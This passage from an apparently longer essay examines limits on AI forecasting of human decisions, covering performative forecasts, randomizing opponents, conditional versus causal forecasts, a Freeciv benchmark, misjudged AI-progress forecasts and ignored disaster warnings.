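The remaining definitions hold if forecasting is treated as an exception, which is easy to allow if it is the only one. But investors, diplomats and military planners all depend on forecasts of what other people will do. If AI can't forecast those decisions much better than we can, its lead in these fields may also be small, unless it can compensate with speed or power over events. Anyone relying on the words "virtually all" would then have to exempt much of finance and foreign policy as well as forecasting tournaments.

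## Forecasts that people react to, and questions about what would happen if

Announcing the chance of an attack or a bank failure can change that chance, because the people involved may hear the forecast and act on it, whereas announcing a hurricane's likely path doesn't change the path. A forecast is self-defeating if it makes the event less likely, as when a warning leads the defender to send troops and the attacker gives up. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the event more likely, as when customers hear that their bank may fail and rush to withdraw their money.

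*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a published forecast can make it wrong. Correcting a forecast for the public's reaction doesn't obviously help, because people will react differently to the corrected forecast.

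### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that this series of corrections can end. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a probability f that one country will attack another. The defender prepares more thoroughly the higher f is, so the true chance of an attack becomes 0.6 − 0.5f. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance is 30%, and if the forecaster publishes 30%, it is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the true chance it produces, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

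A self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. The true chance is at or above the forecast when the forecast is 0%, and at or below it when the forecast is 100%, so without jumps the two must be equal somewhere from 0% to 100%.

Real reactions can change abruptly, though. Suppose the defender mobilizes only if the forecast is at least 50%, and the true chance is 10% with mobilization and 60% without it. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts can still match the outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In this example, the forecaster could say 49% about 78% of the time and 50% otherwise. The forecasts and the true chances would both average about 49%, but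 this wouldn't help the defender, because the true chance is always either 10% or 60%.

Economies may also lack a correct public forecast for a different reason. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

### Learning and steering

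*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in machine learning. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about, and calls a self-consistent model "performatively stable". It shows when a developer can reach a stable model just by retraining on the latest outcomes. This works in the attack example. Starting from 60%, the forecasts would be 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and the error would halve each time. If each extra point of forecast lowered the true chance by more than a point, the corrections would overshoot too far for the forecasts to settle on the correct one.

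Retraining works for a bank that makes thousands of loans a month and can measure how borrowers react. Someone forecasting a war sees only whether one attack happened, and can't rerun the crisis with a different forecast. To publish 40% straight away, the forecaster would have to know in advance how the defender would react.

Performative forecasts also weaken the Brier score's incentive for honesty. In the attack example, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.7f + 2f², which is lowest when the forecast f is 42.5%. The true chance is then 38.75%, so the forecaster scores best by exaggerating slightly, though this only improves the expected score from 0.24 to 0.23875. But a forecaster who cared only about preventing attacks would publish 100%, which lowers the chance of an attack to 10% as long as people keep believing the forecasts.

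Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning how people behave from steering them, and a forecaster can get a good score by doing either. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so much that a bank's chance of failing always equals the published figure. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated. Forecasting 50% for every bank gets a Brier score of 0.25 and causes half of them to fail, while forecasting 0% gets a perfect score and causes none to fail. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can match the true chances exactly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

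People may also change their behavior to get a more favorable forecast. If banks learn that an AI treats late payments as a sign of bankruptcy, a struggling supplier has a reason to pay its most visible bills on time. Late payments then become a less reliable sign.

A forecast that nobody sees can't influence anyone, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in saying that performativity occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Most tournament forecasts probably have little effect on wars or elections. A superintelligence with a reputation for being right would have a much larger effect, so its accuracy in a tournament might not carry over to forecasts that governments acted on. It would also score poorly on some of its most useful forecasts. If it named the conspirators in a coup, as Douthat imagined, and the dictator arrested them, the coup it had predicted wouldn't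 happen.

### Opponents who randomize

An opponent may also try to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The predictor wins if the choices match, and otherwise the opponent wins. If the opponent tosses a fair coin and keeps it hidden, every method of prediction is right half the time and the best possible Brier score is 0.25, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child. Anyone with a coin can therefore hold a much stronger player to an even result, which a weak player can't do in chess.

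If the options aren't equally valuable, the opponent's choice may be easier to predict, but the prediction can still be useless. Suppose an attacker can strike a port worth 3 or an airfield worth 1, and the defender can protect only one of them. The attacker's best strategy against a clever defender is to choose at random, striking the airfield with probability ¾ and the port with probability ¼. A forecaster who predicts the airfield is right 75% of the time. If the defender protects the airfield, the expected loss is ¼ × 3 = 0.75. If the defender protects the port, it is ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Knowing the attacker's exact odds therefore doesn't reduce the defender's expected loss.

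Governments and companies rarely choose truly at random, so a better forecaster could still predict some of what they do. People who try to act randomly without a coin or dice tend to switch between options too often. If an opponent in matching pennies switches 60% of the time, a predictor who always expects a switch wins 60% of the games. In most real decisions, one option is clearly better than the others, so choosing at random would risk picking a worse one. Even a general who tosses a coin to decide where to land has to gather ships, fuel and troops beforehand. An AI that could examine satellite images, shipping records and local news together might notice such preparations earlier than people do.

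An opponent who knows that someone is trying to predict their actions can plant false signs. In 1944 the Allies invented an army in southeast England to convince Germany that they would land near Calais instead of in Normandy. A more intelligent forecaster should be harder to fool, but may face a more intelligent deceiver. If both sides have equally good AI, it isn't clear that either becomes easier to predict.

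### Conditional and causal forecasts

Someone choosing a policy usually wants to know what the choice would change. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that an event Y will happen. A conditional forecast gives the chance of Y in the futures where another event X happens. A causal forecast gives the chance of Y if someone makes X happen, with everything before that moment unchanged.

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead anyone who treats it as causal. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI. The model estimated about a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that Congress would pass the law only after some great shock, which would also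 make a disaster likely, not that the law would cause disasters.

With some invented numbers, we can see how this happens. Let the chance of a shock be 2%. The law passes 60% of the time after a shock and 0.3% of the time otherwise, which makes its overall chance about 1.5%. In both situations the law reduces the risk of a disaster:

| | Risk of disaster with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|
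| After a shock | 75% | 90% |
| Without a shock | 5% | 7% |

About 80% of the futures in which the law passes include a shock, compared with less than 1% of those in which it doesn't. The conditional forecasts are therefore about 61% with the law and 8% without it, close to the model's answers. But the law would reduce the risk, even though these forecasts make it look very harmful. The risk would be 6.4% if Congress passed the law whether or not there was a shock, compared with 8.7% if it never passed the law.

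Alexander relays a proposal from researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute to solve this by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances separately, as the table does for shocks. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. This works only if the forecaster has thought of the circumstances that matter. It also goes wrong if the list includes effects of the decision itself, because holding those fixed leaves out part of the decision's effect.

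FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, takes a less formal approach. It tells its system to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The method is meant only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and the decision maker has to supply the background. The company thinks the method works about as well as a great human adviser, but bases that on the reasoning it has observed rather than on a scored test. Such a test is hard to run because the decision maker can choose only one option.

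### Testing causal forecasts in a strategy game

Researchers know little about how well AI answers conditional questions, but the evidence is less encouraging than the results from ordinary tournaments. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a test about a year ago and found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement and planned to have a better measurement within a few months.

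For causal questions, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a free computer game modeled on *Civilization*, in which several nations build cities, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe how the test works:

1. The researchers run a game to turn 60 and save it.
2. A language model reads a report on each nation's cities, money, technology and history.
3. The model forecasts later events, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities on turn 240.
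4. The researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and ask for new forecasts.
5. They play both versions to the end and score each forecast against its own version.

The experiments so far have tested two changes, making one nation a republic and giving it 500 gold. Across nine models, forecasts were slightly more accurate when the model was told about the change. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 on the switch to a republic, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Ordinary questions were hard too, with the nine models averaging Brier scores of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Most of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. The only human comparison was a pilot with ten people, who did about as well as a forecast that treated every answer as equally likely.

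Lee and colleagues also suggest playing the same position many times with different random numbers. The share of games in which an event happened would be close to its true probability, which can't be observed for real events. Researchers could then measure the irreducible uncertainty and see how much the best forecasters could still improve.

That measurement would apply only to the game. The game's nations follow fixed rules and don't adapt to an opponent as people do, so the test leaves out much of what makes people hard to forecast. Alexander hopes that the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in the real world, but nobody has yet checked whether they are.

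### Forecasts of AI progress

An event with no precedent is hard to forecast because it has no obvious base rate. In the simulated games, models often failed to allow for large losses. On the longest forecasts, about half of the nations' treasuries ended below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts.

The progress of AI itself has surprised most forecasters, including very good ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with results:

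| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like a Millennium Problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

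The September result was OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can break down. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Problems. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. AI had therefore solved two Millennium Problems in one year, although leading forecasters had put the chance of it solving even one that year at about 5%.

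Some low forecasts were more sensible than they look. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that one of its questions counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had recognized the solution. Clay waits at least two years after publication before doing so. The superforecaster Dan Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median. Neither of the 2026 proofs can be recognized by the end of 2027, so his 2% may be a good forecast.

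Small print can't explain errors on benchmark scores, though. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests. Experts in the field gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so they were closer on all three. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would make the three together about 17 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts would. They weren't independent, because one fast trend affected all three.

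A likely reason is that superforecasters rely on base rates and expect the world to change slowly, which is usually wise. Mayland noted that the Millennium Problems had existed for roughly a century on average and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. That record was weak evidence of what a new kind of mathematician could do.

The September proof also shows how a prediction can help cause an event. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, reports that OpenAI began work on the problem only after hearing rumors that Anthropic was about to announce a solution. OpenAI solved it within about a week, using up to 10,000 AI agents at once. Anthropic didn't have a complete solution, but the rumors led OpenAI to find one. Anyone estimating the chance of a proof that year would have needed to foresee the competition between the companies as well as the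 mathematics.

Always expecting faster progress wouldn't be a reliable correction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap on real work inside AI companies, where the tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time are about 33 times shorter than one popular extrapolation from benchmarks implies. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that people who predicted AI's abilities well by extending trend lines have been worse at predicting the politics around it. A superintelligence might know when to trust a trend, but its skill on ordinary forecasting questions would be weak evidence that it did.

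### Unused warnings

A correct warning may not save anyone if people don't act on it. In October 1985, scientists published a hazard map of Nevado del Ruiz, an active volcano in Colombia, which showed the town of Armero in the path of possible mudflows. The volcano erupted on November 13 and melted part of its ice cap. The mud took more than two hours to reach Armero, but most people were still there, and more than 20,000 died. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who studied the disaster, blamed misjudgment and indecision, including by officials who didn't want to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary.

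In July 2021, Europe's flood-warning system alerted German authorities several days ahead to the risk of serious flooding. The district government in the Ahr valley didn't order people near the river to leave until about 11 p.m. on July 14, when the flood had already struck places upstream. More than 130 people died in the valley.

Better forecasts might have helped in both cases, but to different degrees. Officials in Armero had a map of where the mud would go but didn't know when, so a reliable forecast for that night might have persuaded them to act. In the Ahr valley, a more accurate forecast of the river's height would have helped only if someone had used it to issue an order in time. Greater accuracy changes the outcome when doubt about the forecast stops people from acting, but not when nobody has the authority, the money or a workable plan.

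Alexander says it is also hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. Harford argues that much of a forecast's value comes from the process of making it, because a good planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think through what might happen. Officials who only receive a number from a machine miss that discussion and may be less prepared to use the forecast.

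False alarms make trust harder to keep. Suppose evacuating a town costs a tenth as much as the losses it would prevent, so a 20% chance of disaster is reason enough to evacuate. Even if every 20% forecast is right, the first three evacuations have a 51% chance of all being unnecessary, and residents might reasonably stop listening before the fourth. If a better forecaster could identify the more dangerous cases and warn only when the chance was 60%, the chance of three unnecessary evacuations in a row would fall to about 6%.
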